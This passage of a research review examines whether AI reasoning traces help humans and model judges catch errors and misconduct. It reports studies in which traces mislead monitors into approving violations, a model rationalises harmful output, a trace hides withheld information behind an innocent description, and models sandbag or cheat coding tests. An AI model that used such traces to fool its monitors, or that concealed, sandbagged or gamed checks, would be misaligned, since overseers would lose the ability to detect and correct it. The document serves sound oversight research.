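A reviewer may also need to notice faulty reasoning, whether or not the answer is correct. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 crowd workers. Each read one item: an image, a short scenario, a chain of reasoning about whether someone's conduct was morally acceptable, and a verdict. GPT-4V wrote the original reasoning, and another model and two human annotators checked that it was sound. The researchers then added one flaw to some of the chains: the omission of a necessary premise or step, a contradiction between two statements, or a hallucinated detail that was in neither the image nor the text.

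Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated their agreement with the verdict and their willingness to trust the system with similar judgements, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement | Trust | d′ compared with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 0.75 |
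| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 1.4 |

(The d′ column is again calculated from the published rates.)

People caught about two thirds of the contradictions and hallucinations, so they can find faults in a trace when asked to look, but they missed most of the omissions. An omission is harder to notice because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may also have noticed the gap but considered the missing step too obvious to need stating. Omissions were the most common flaw GPT-5.2 found when the researchers had it examine the unedited reasoning of six models that handle both images and text.

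This is discouraging for human monitors, because a trace can also mislead by omission. The comparison is loose, though, since a thoughtful reader can reconstruct a missing premise in a moral argument but may have no way to infer a motive that never appeared in the trace.

When participants missed an error, they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Those who noticed one gave much lower ratings (3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust, compared with 4.08 and 3.12). The paper's abstract goes too far in concluding that users often equate trust with agreement regardless of flaws in the reasoning, since contradictions and hallucinations lowered both ratings on average. People who agreed with the verdict did report fewer errors, but they may have read less carefully because they agreed, or people who found an error may have stopped agreeing.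 The researchers caution that their results don't show that agreement reduces attention.

They also varied the tone of the chains. Some used hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps", some used confident words such as "definitely" and "clear", and the rest were neutral. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Tone had no measurable effect on agreement or trust.

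Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. But their flagging rates for each tone seem to combine sound and flawed chains, because participants flagged 58% of flawed chains on average, more than the rate for any tone. So with confident wording, participants may have missed more errors, raised fewer false alarms, or both. If both happened, confident wording mainly made people less willing to flag any chain and left them about as able to tell sound reasoning from flawed. They report that the effect was strongest for omissions, which suggests that at least some of it came from missed errors.

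The researchers also gave models the same task, and omissions were again the hardest errors to detect. With a general question about errors, the models detected 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of sound chains. Listing the types of error to look for improved the models' discrimination, raising detection to 79% with the same rate of false alarms (d′ rose from about 0.35 to 1.65). Instructions aimed specifically at omissions made the models more likely to flag any chain, raising detection to 90% but false alarms to 50% (d′ fell to about 1.3). A checklist of error types might also help human reviewers, but the experiment did not test this.

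### Telling which steps mattered

Someone who reads a trace to find out how a model reached its answer has to judge which parts of the text made a difference. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They treated each sentence of a trace as a step. To find out whether a later step depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier step, left everything else in place and had the model write the later step again. In symbols, step s_t depends on step s_c if and only if

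M(q, s_1 … s_(t−1)) ≉ M(q, s_1 … s_(t−1) without s_c)

Here q is the problem, M(…) is the next sentence the model writes after the given text, and ≉ means the two sentences differ in meaning. The model always generated its most probable next word, so random variation couldn't cause a difference. Another language model rated how similar the two sentences were, and the researchers used only clear cases.

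The traces came from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had solved 15 easy arithmetic problems. Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Exactly one of the four would change the target sentence if deleted. As a hint, participants also saw how the target sentence would begin after that deletion.

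Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best participant got 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did those with a background in science or experience with AI. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time (42% according to the paper's abstract). Readers therefore shared an impression of how the text fitted together, but it was usually wrong about what affected the model's next sentence.

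One of the paper's examples, a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, helps explain why. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though most readers would probably pick a sentence before the target that gives the same distance. When the researchers deleted the filler, the model started its next sentence differently. Deleting the sentence with the distance didn't change the target's meaning, presumably because the distance also appears in the problem.

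So the test measures what affects the wording and order of the text as well as what supports the conclusion. A reader who picks the sentence about the distance has understood the argument but gets the question wrong. The low scores show that people can't tell from reading a trace which of its sentences influenced what the model wrote next. They don't show that people can't follow a derivation or find a mistake in one.

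Accuracy also differed between the models, at 37.8% for R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3. The Qwen3 score is below chance, which suggests that plausible but irrelevant sentences drew people away from the right one. But the difference comes from about 25 questions per model, all about simple arithmetic.

How much this matters for oversight depends on what the reader is trying to find out. It matters little to someone checking a proof. Someone who finds a plan to cheat in a trace also has good reason to investigate, even without knowing exactly what the plan influenced. It matters more when a trace contains both a harmful motive and an innocent reason for the same action. To tell which one led to the action, a reviewer would have to make a kind of judgement that Levy and colleagues found people make badly. Deleting sentences from the trace and rerunning the model, as the researchers did, could provide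 better evidence.

### Reading the records of agents

Each trace in these experiments explains a single answer. An agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, produces a longer record in which reasoning alternates with actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how well users find errors in such records. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a browser and shows the user its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

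In the first study, participants supervised the agent on three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked, but many of the results were still wrong. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave an incorrect result. The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it instead. Only three of the participants noticed. In another task, a participant read and believed a record that listed three items added to a shopping cart when the agent had added only two. Another participant said, "I'm just gonna trust it," on seeing that the agent was using an unofficial website.

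For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of the record and asked participants whether the agent's answer was correct. A flowchart showed the steps the agent had taken. A text summary linked its claims to screenshots. A checklist showed which task requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed.

| Summary | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right |
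|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Participants judged wrong answers least accurately with the flowchart, the summary that most emphasized the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, their most common reason was that the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". An agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake in one step, which is easy to miss in an overview of the plan. But participants also used the process to find errors, and several complained that the checklist gave too little context to understand what the agent had done.

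These percentages are weak evidence about the designs. Each rate for wrong answers comes from about 23 judgements. Each design also had its own tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. The full record was available in every condition, so the study can't show whether people would have done better or worse without it. The participants' reasons are more informative because they describe how a trace can reassure someone who is looking for errors.

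In the third study, the researchers tested a new interface based on the checklist. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the original interface (0.85). These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but they suggest that an interface can make reviewers faster and more confident without making them much more accurate.

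Outside the laboratory, many users don't read the whole record. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers described setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) surveys research on how people read agent records and describes developers' oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb. In such cases, a trace may fail as a safeguard because nobody reads the relevant part.

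People also tend to look for problems only after seeing a sign of one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a defect that the available tests didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. The study mainly examined how people inspect finished code, so it provides little evidence about the effect of reading the agent's reasoning.

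When people monitor an agent live, text explaining what it is doing can also distract them from its actions. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes a study of people overseeing agents on websites designed to manipulate their users. Participants saw the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight of them described switching between the two and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly.

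This last study comes closest to a search for harmful behaviour, but the manipulation came from the websites. None of these studies asked people to find misconduct by the AI itself and compared those who could read its reasoning with those who saw only its actions. The evidence on human monitors is therefore indirect and mixed. People noticed most contradictions and invented details when asked to look for errors, so they would probably notice an open admission of misconduct if they read the passage containing it. They did much worse when something was missing from the text or when a sensible process led to a bad result. An agent that misbehaves without writing down its intention could leave a record with both features.

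## Experiments on language models judging answers with and without the reasoning

A language model can process every word of a trace, so it avoids the gaps left by developers who spot-check their agents' records, but reading the trace may not improve its judgment. Researchers can test this more cleanly on models than on people because they can show a model the same answer with and without the reasoning, and it carries no memory from one trial to the next.

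### Judges that rely on what they know

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, ran this test with ten judges. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, generated the answers and traces for 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions has questions about single facts, HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, GSM8K has school-level word problems, and MATH-500 has harder competition problems. The judges had to reply only "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. The pass rate is the share of answers they called certain, and agreement is the share of their verdicts that matched the reference answers.

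On Natural Questions, only 23.2% of the answers were right. When Qwen3-8B itself was the judge, it passed 57.8% of them without the trace and 88.0% with it. The pass rate also rose for the six other judges that Tu and colleagues class as weak. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of three they class as strong, the pass rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8% with the trace, and agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0%.

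| Judge (without trace → with trace) | Agreement | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4% → 52.8% | 75% → 85% | 19% → 57% | 1.54 → 0.87 | 0.10 → −0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 1.73 → 1.51 | −0.35 → −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → 0.03 |
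| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → 0.64 |

(The last four columns follow from the shares of mistaken verdicts that Tu and colleagues report.)

Tu and colleagues take the results for Claude and DeepSeek as a sign that strong judges can use a trace to find errors they had overlooked. Claude did catch more errors with the trace, but it also rejected 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%. Its overall accuracy still rose because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong. A judge that rejected every answer would have been right 76.8% of the time, slightly more often than Claude was without the trace. According to the bell-curve model behind d′ and c, Claude could have reached about 87% accuracy without reading the reasoning if it had applied its stricter criterion to the answers alone.

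All ten judges had a lower d′ with the trace than without it. The sample contained only 116 correct answers, so the drop for any one judge could be chance, and the shifts in the criterion may account for part of it. But these figures give no evidence that the traces helped any judge tell right answers from wrong ones.

Two of the paper's examples suggest why traces might push judges in opposite directions. Asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is, Qwen3-8B first placed the song on the wrong album, then produced a consistent story about a fan with a connection to the band. A judge without the correct answer has no obvious reason to doubt this story. Asked when Toyota first came to the United States, the model went back and forth between 1957 and 1958 before settling on 1958, which was wrong. The answer alone would not have shown this uncertainty. A judge told to pass only answers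 it is sure of may be right not to pass one whose trace shows such uncertainty, but a trace can also show uncertainty before reaching a correct answer.

Stricter judging didn't improve agreement on every dataset. On HotpotQA, where 26.6% of the answers were right, DeepSeek's agreement fell from 78.6% to 76.8% with the trace because it rejected many more correct answers. Claude's fell from 84.6% to 78.4%.

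Most answers in the mathematical datasets were correct, so a judge that accepted more of them could appear more accurate. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 75.2% without the traces to 94.6% with them, but a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94.0%. With the traces, Qwen3-8B accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12. On MATH-500, where 84.8% of answers were correct, its agreement rose from 85.0% to 86.6%. Tu and colleagues then drew a balanced sample of 70 correct and 70 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, where the trace lowered Qwen3-8B's agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%. Five of the six judges they tested on this sample did worse with the trace, including GPT-4o, which fell from 95.7% to 90.0%.

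This result counts against the idea that traces help when a reader can check each step. But the judges had to give their verdicts without writing out their own reasoning, which Tu and colleagues list as a limitation. A judge in that position may have little basis for a verdict beyond how the derivation reads.

The trace also had a similar effect on the model that had just written it. In another sample from Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers when it judged them right after writing them. As a separate judge, it accepted 61.7% with the trace and 53.7% without it. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern, but the trace made little difference for Qwen3-32B in this sample. So the higher acceptance rate doesn't seem to depend on the judge treating the trace as someone else's testimony.

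### Judges that can check the answer against an image

These judges could compare an answer only with what they had learned in training. Cai and colleagues gave their judges independent evidence in the form of an image, along with a question about it and a proposed answer. The images were medical scans, charts and pictures that tend to make models invent details. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 180 such questions, 84 correctly and 96 wrongly. Fourteen judges then rated each answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and the researchers counted the top two ratings as acceptance.

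The researchers held the image, question and answer fixed and varied only the text that came with the answer. One text was the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote together with its answer. Another was a plain post-hoc justification, for which they gave the same model the answer and asked why it was right. Each text in a third group argued for the answer using one of 41 persuasion techniques. All the texts were about 80 to 100 words long, so the reasoning traces were far shorter than those of current reasoning models.

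Two other texts served as controls. The empty explanation used the language of careful analysis but contained nothing specific to the image or the answer. The mismatched explanation was a reasoning trace for a different item from the same domain.

| Text shown with the answer | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected correct answers | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
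| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched explanation | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

(All figures are averages over the 14 judges.)

Reasoning traces reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 13.8 percentage points. Plain justifications reduced it by 12.7 points, and deliberate persuasion had about the same effect (12.5). Rejection of correct answers fell nearly as far. The average judge therefore became more likely to accept answers, with no clear change in its ability to tell correct ones from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in people.

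The average change in d′ is uncertain, though. For reasoning traces, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.31, which allows for a slight loss or a useful gain. Changes for individual judges ranged from −0.29 to 0.66. The criterion shifted more consistently, moving toward acceptance for 12 of the 14 judges.

Overall accuracy again reflected little of this, falling by less than two points on average. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became 1.7 to 6.7 points more accurate even though the share of wrong answers it rejected fell by 8 to 10 points.

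The empty text made judges slightly stricter, so neither the mere presence of an explanation nor a longer prompt explains why judges became readier to accept answers. Fluent prose and the right technical vocabulary aren't sufficient causes either, because the mismatched text had both and moved all 14 judges toward rejection. The remaining candidate is text that supports the particular answer. The supporting texts both argued for the answer and restated it as settled, so the controls don't establish whether the argument matters or whether the restatement would be enough. The sample of empty text in the paper also ends with a statement of only moderate confidence, which may have made judges a little warier than a more assured empty text would have.

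Supporting text changed firm verdicts as well as doubtful ones. When a supporting text accompanied wrong answers that judges had called "definitely incorrect", the judges accepted 36–39% of them and called 23% "definitely correct". With the empty text, they accepted 10% and called 7% "definitely correct".

Ignorance of the right answer doesn't fully explain the errors either. The researchers planted wrong answers to 70 easy questions. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly on their own and rejected 83.7% of the planted answers when no explanation came with them. When persuasive texts accompanied the same answers, the rejection rate fell to about 77%, and it fell for 11 of the 14 judges. The drop was smaller than on the harder questions, but even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which answered all the easy questions correctly, had its rejection rate fall by 6.2 percentage points.

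In another test, judges rejected fewer wrong answers when the explanation also pointed to the evidence. The test used 120 questions about objects in everyday scenes, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with a plain justification, and 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named. In the maze experiments, where highlighted paths helped people, a wrong path visibly went through a wall. A box around the wrong object shows no such error. It only confirms that the object is there, and the judge still has to work out which object the question is about.

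Changing the form of the task didn't remove the effect. When six open-source judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with about 14 points when they answered directly. When the researchers merged the explanation and the answer into a single response, the increase grew to 20–23 points. Giving a judge a model's complete response as one piece of text may therefore produce a larger effect than in the main experiment.

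### What in the text moves a judge

Cai and colleagues had three models rate how much persuasive rhetoric, such as flattery and appeals to authority, each of the 41 techniques produced. The ratings were uncorrelated with how far each technique lowered judges' rejection of wrong answers. Texts built on threats, which the raters found the most rhetorical, lowered rejection about as much as dense factual argument, which they found the least rhetorical. An ordinary justification from a model not told to persuade works just as well, so a filter that screens explanations for manipulative language would miss most of the problem.

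Tu and colleagues tried to isolate two features of the trace, fluency and factual accuracy. They took Qwen3-8B's answers and traces for a sample of questions from Natural Questions; 44.8% of the answers were right. To disrupt fluency, they inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the traces, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. To disrupt accuracy as well, they made some of these statements false. They left the answers unchanged.

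| Judge | No trace | Original trace | Irrelevant facts at the start | Irrelevant facts at the end | One fact at the start made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

(The figures are pass rates.)

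The true but irrelevant statements accounted for most of the change. Placed at the start of the trace, they cancelled its entire persuasive effect on Qwen3-8B. Making one of them false lowered the pass rate a little further for four of the six judges in this test, and adding more false statements had no consistent effect. The researchers conclude that both fluency and factuality matter, but the evidence for fluency is much stronger. "Fluency" may be the wrong word, though, because each inserted sentence reads well by itself. The insertions break the connection between sentences, which a judge could reasonably take as a sign that the generator had malfunctioned.

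The strong judges reacted the most. When the irrelevant facts came at the start, DeepSeek accepted 1.0% of the answers, although nearly half were correct. So these judges also respond to text that has no bearing on the answer, but here it made them reject too many answers. The mismatched explanations in the experiment by Cai and colleagues had a similar effect, raising the share of correct answers rejected from 23.3% to 54.0%.

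Most judges reacted less to irrelevant facts at the end of the trace than at the beginning. Tu and colleagues compare this to a person who finds an error early in an argument and dismisses the rest. If judges treat genuine errors the same way, they will tend to overlook mistakes late in a long derivation. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, though, because it tested irrelevant facts rather than genuine errors.

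Both sets of manipulations suggest that judges respond mainly to coherence. Judges become stricter when the reasoning is incoherent or doesn't fit the answer, and most become more willing to accept the answer when the reasoning is coherent and does fit. For judges that evaluate agents, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only an agent's written reasoning can greatly increase how often they approve tasks the agent has failed.

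### Whether a stronger judge resists

In both studies, stronger judges were harder to persuade on average. Tu and colleagues class Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek as strong because of their size and question-answering accuracy, and these three judges were the least swayed by Qwen3-8B's traces. In the image experiment, adding supporting text to wrong answers lowered the rate at which the eight open-source judges rejected them by about 20 points. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary judges and rose for the other two.

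But when Tu and colleagues tried stronger generators, the strong judges lost their advantage. The table gives the percentage-point change in each judge's pass rate on Natural Questions when the judge saw the trace.

| Judge | Traces by Qwen3-8B (23.2% right) | Qwen3-14B (31.2% right) | Qwen3-32B (35.6% right) | DeepSeek-V3.1 (46.4% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +30.2 | +31.0 | +29.8 | +47.6 |
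| GPT-4o | −2.8 | +6.6 | +5.0 | +38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −20.4 | +0.6 | −8.6 | +49.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −24.2 | −3.6 | −3.0 | +21.0 |

Claude's agreement improved only with Qwen3-8B's traces. It stayed at 77.2% with Qwen3-14B's traces and fell from 73.0% to 70.4% with Qwen3-32B's. DeepSeek's traces misled every judge that saw them. Claude's pass rate, for example, rose from 48.8% to 69.8%, and its agreement dropped from 90.0% to 55.8%.

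DeepSeek's traces made both judges worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, whereas a lower criterion alone would have made them accept more of both. With the trace in view, Claude accepted 63% of the wrong answers, up from 12%, but only 78% of the correct ones, down from 92%. Its d′ fell from about 2.6 to 0.4, and GPT-4o's fell from 2.5 to 0.7. The wrong answers were not unusually hard to recognise, since Claude had rejected 88% of them when it saw only the answer, but the traces somehow led it to accept many of these.

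Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when its answer is wrong. They didn't test this, and the generators may differ in other ways. For example, all the judges were far better at assessing DeepSeek's bare answers than Qwen3-8B's. Better traces can't explain that gap, because the judges saw no traces with those answers. Differences in how the generators phrased their answers or how openly they expressed doubt could have affected the comparison.

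If the explanation is right, a judge's strength relative to the writer matters more than its strength alone. Consistent with this, DeepSeek became much stricter when it read the smallest Qwen model's traces, but it passed 95.8% of its own answers when it saw the reasoning.

The image experiments offer less support for the idea. GPT-5.4 is larger than GPT-5.4 mini and answered more of the questions correctly, but the smaller model's plain justifications still reduced the share of wrong answers GPT-5.4 rejected from 35.4% to 27.1%. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most questions correctly of any judge (73.9%, compared with 52.2% for GPT-5.4 mini), but GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning traces still reduced the share of wrong answers Gemini rejected from 40.6% to 30.2%.

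Cai and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Flash, though much better at the task than GPT-5.4 mini, was no more persuasive as a writer. Its justifications for GPT-5.4 mini's answers lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.4 points, compared with 12.7 points when GPT-5.4 mini wrote them. In a smaller test with eight judges, Gemini 3 Flash supplied both the answers and the reasoning. The rejection rate then fell by 12.7 points, compared with 13.6 points for the same judges when GPT-5.4 mini supplied both.

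Differences between the studies could account for this. The judges in the image experiments could check what they read against the image, and when the researchers replaced it with a blank one, d′ fell in 40 of 44 comparisons. The judges of factual questions had only their own memory, which a confident and detailed trace may contradict. Similarly, Si and colleagues found that people's d′ was higher with Wikipedia passages and an explanation than with the explanation alone. The texts in the image experiments were also short, which may have limited a better writer's advantage.

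A judge's general ability doesn't reliably predict whether supporting text will sway it, either. In the image experiment, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna did not become more likely to accept answers when shown supporting text. Pro was among the better judges at answering the questions, but Luna got only 47.2% right, a lower score than several of the judges that were swayed.

The two judges also resisted in different ways. Pro's criterion rose by 0.11 or 0.12 whether the text supported the answer or was empty, so the support itself made no difference. The settings may partly explain this, because the researchers ran every judge at the lowest reasoning level its provider allowed, and that level was higher for Pro than for the other Gemini models. Luna's criterion also hardly moved, but its d′ rose by 0.22 to 0.50 with supporting text. It also rose by 0.29 with the empty text, so the content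 of the explanations may account for only part of the increase. On the questions about everyday scenes, the share of wrong answers Luna rejected fell from 75.0% to 70.8% with a plain justification, so its resistance did not fully carry over to a new task.

A judge's accuracy on bare answers is also a poor guide to how traces will affect it. Of the ten judges in the first experiment, GLM-4-Z1-32B was the most accurate on Natural Questions when it saw only the answers, at 79.4%. When it also saw Qwen3-8B's traces, its pass rate nearly doubled, from 32.2% to 63.6%. A developer therefore has to test a judge with traces from the model it will assess, and repeat the test when that model changes. A developer who tested Claude only on the three Qwen models would have concluded that traces make it more cautious.

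## Experiments on monitors that look for misconduct in reasoning traces

The judges in the experiments above read arguments that an answer was correct. A monitor looking for misconduct may instead read an argument that the rules allowed what the model did.

### Violations approved after reading the trace

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to behave in one way and then instructed it to do the opposite. In one setting, the training rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, such as how to rob a bank. In the other four, it recommended one of two options, and the training rewarded it for favouring the safe one, the risky one, the immediate payoff or the larger but later payoff, depending on the setting. In each of ten rounds of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 responses to every request, each with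 a trace and an answer, and was trained toward the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest. The training put no direct pressure on the reasoning in the traces.

Howe and Carroll then gave the model about 60 new requests per setting, along with a "constitution", a list of principles that opposed what the training had rewarded. As training progressed, the model broke the constitution more often, and its traces increasingly included arguments that this was acceptable. In one trace, the model reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness and help combat racism. They call this motivated reasoning, a psychology term for reasoning toward a conclusion one already wants by stressing the points in its favour and playing down the rest.

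The monitor was the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, without the extra training. It read the constitution and the model's answer, with or without the trace, and decided whether the response followed the spirit of the constitution. The researchers counted the violations that the monitor caught when it saw only the answer but approved when it also saw the trace. This count rose during training in all five settings.

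Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable model from Google, was much harder to mislead. The trace changed its verdict in this way on at most two of about 60 responses, regardless of how long the monitored model had trained. Gemini also reasoned before giving a verdict, so its better performance may not be due to size alone.

The prompts may have encouraged motivated reasoning. In the four settings with two options, the main prompt told the model to state what it thought was the right answer before working through the constitution, so it discussed the principles only after committing to an answer. Howe and Carroll reply that the model knew from the start that it would have to address the principles. When they used prompts that simply told the model to follow the constitution, it complied more often, but in most settings compliance still fell as training went on, and motivated reasoning usually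 still increased.

### The missing half of the comparison

A trace can change a monitor's verdict on a violation in two directions, and Howe and Carroll report only one of them. They don't count the violations that the monitor missed when it saw only the answer but caught when it also saw the trace. The trace changes the total number of violations caught by

(violations caught only with the trace) − (violations caught only without it)

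and the paper gives only the second term. Suppose that 40 of 60 responses break the constitution and that the monitor catches 24 of them from the answers alone. With the traces, it approves 8 of those 24. If the traces also expose 3 of the 16 violations it had missed, it now catches 19 and the traces have done harm. If they expose 12, it catches 28 and the traces have helped. The paper's count would be 8 in both cases, so the net effect of the traces is unknown.

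The count could also have risen without the traces becoming more persuasive, because the model broke the constitution more often as training went on. If the traces had misled the monitor about a constant one in five of the violations it could otherwise catch, the count would still have gone up. To show that the traces became more persuasive, the researchers would have to divide the count by the number of violations the monitor caught from the answer alone, but they plot only the count.

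Some of the verdicts may have changed for reasons other than persuasion. An unreliable monitor will change some of its verdicts whenever its prompt changes, and Llama 3 8B may be unreliable. Howe and Carroll disagreed with a large proportion of its verdicts when they first used it to identify motivated reasoning. They also ran each experiment only once and reported no error bars.

Finally, the paper doesn't report how the traces affected verdicts on responses that followed the constitution. Without those figures, readers can't calculate d′ or c to tell whether the monitor's discriminability or its criterion changed. The experiment shows that a trace can lead a monitor to abandon a correct verdict, but not how often this happens compared with a trace leading it to abandon a wrong one.

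### How an accurate trace can mislead

A faithful trace can also mislead a monitor. Suppose a model that has learned to favour quick payoffs compares a small sum now with a larger sum later. It gives a lot of weight to the inconvenience of waiting and very little to the larger sum, so it chooses the quick payoff. A trace that records this reasoning accurately is faithful, but a monitor that mistakes it for a balanced comparison may conclude that the choice served the user's long-term interests.

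Howe and Carroll therefore treat faithfulness and motivated reasoning as independent. They didn't test whether their model's traces were faithful, so this is a point about what could happen, not a finding about those traces. Still, it means that better faithfulness would not be enough to protect a monitor from persuasion.

One of Gemini's rare mistakes resembled the invented case. The constitution required the model to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate payoff. In its trace, it played down the value of waiting by writing "I may not even need it in a year". Gemini rated this reasoning as fully genuine.

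*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes two traces in which a model withheld information from a user. The first trace contained an admission that the model was hiding something and a plan for a cover story, so a monitor could catch it by finding the admission. The second contained no admission and described the concealment as offering "a different perspective." To catch it, a monitor would have to compare the response with the information the model had and reject the innocent description.

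A monitor that looks for signs of bias can also use a motivated trace as evidence against the model. Howe and Carroll told Gemini to watch for signs such as logical jumps and vague statements, then had it rate how motivated each trace was from 1 to 5. In a sample of 50 traces from one setting, Gemini's rating was within one point of an author's for 46. So text that could lead a weak monitor to abandon a correct verdict contained evidence that a stronger monitor could use. But Gemini had been told which fault to look for, and only one person checked its ratings.

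### Evidence that traces help monitors

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) want developers to publish how much better a monitor performs with the trace than with the system's actions alone. They argue that efforts to preserve readable traces are justified only if the traces improve the monitor's performance in this comparison.

How much a reasoning trace helps probably depends on what the monitor has to find out. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a system's actions, and they divide these properties into outcomes, processes and influences. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* adopts both the definition and the division. An outcome is a feature of the output, such as whether a piece of code cheats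 its tests. A process is how the model reached the output, for example by using a particular theorem. An influence is something that affected the answer, such as a hint or a bias. A monitor can in principle recognise an outcome from the output alone, but identical outputs can result from different influences, so the trace should matter most for influences.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. According to the same paper, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that monitors reading traces were highly reliable at catching frontier models cheating on coding tasks. Li and Siegel (2025) had less consistent success detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities.

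*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares how often the traces and answers of open models acknowledge the influence of misleading hints. A monitor that read only the answer would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. For two of the models, it would have missed more than 90%. The answer acknowledged the hint when the trace did not in only 0.5% of cases. In 11.8% of the cases where the hint influenced the model, neither text acknowledged it.

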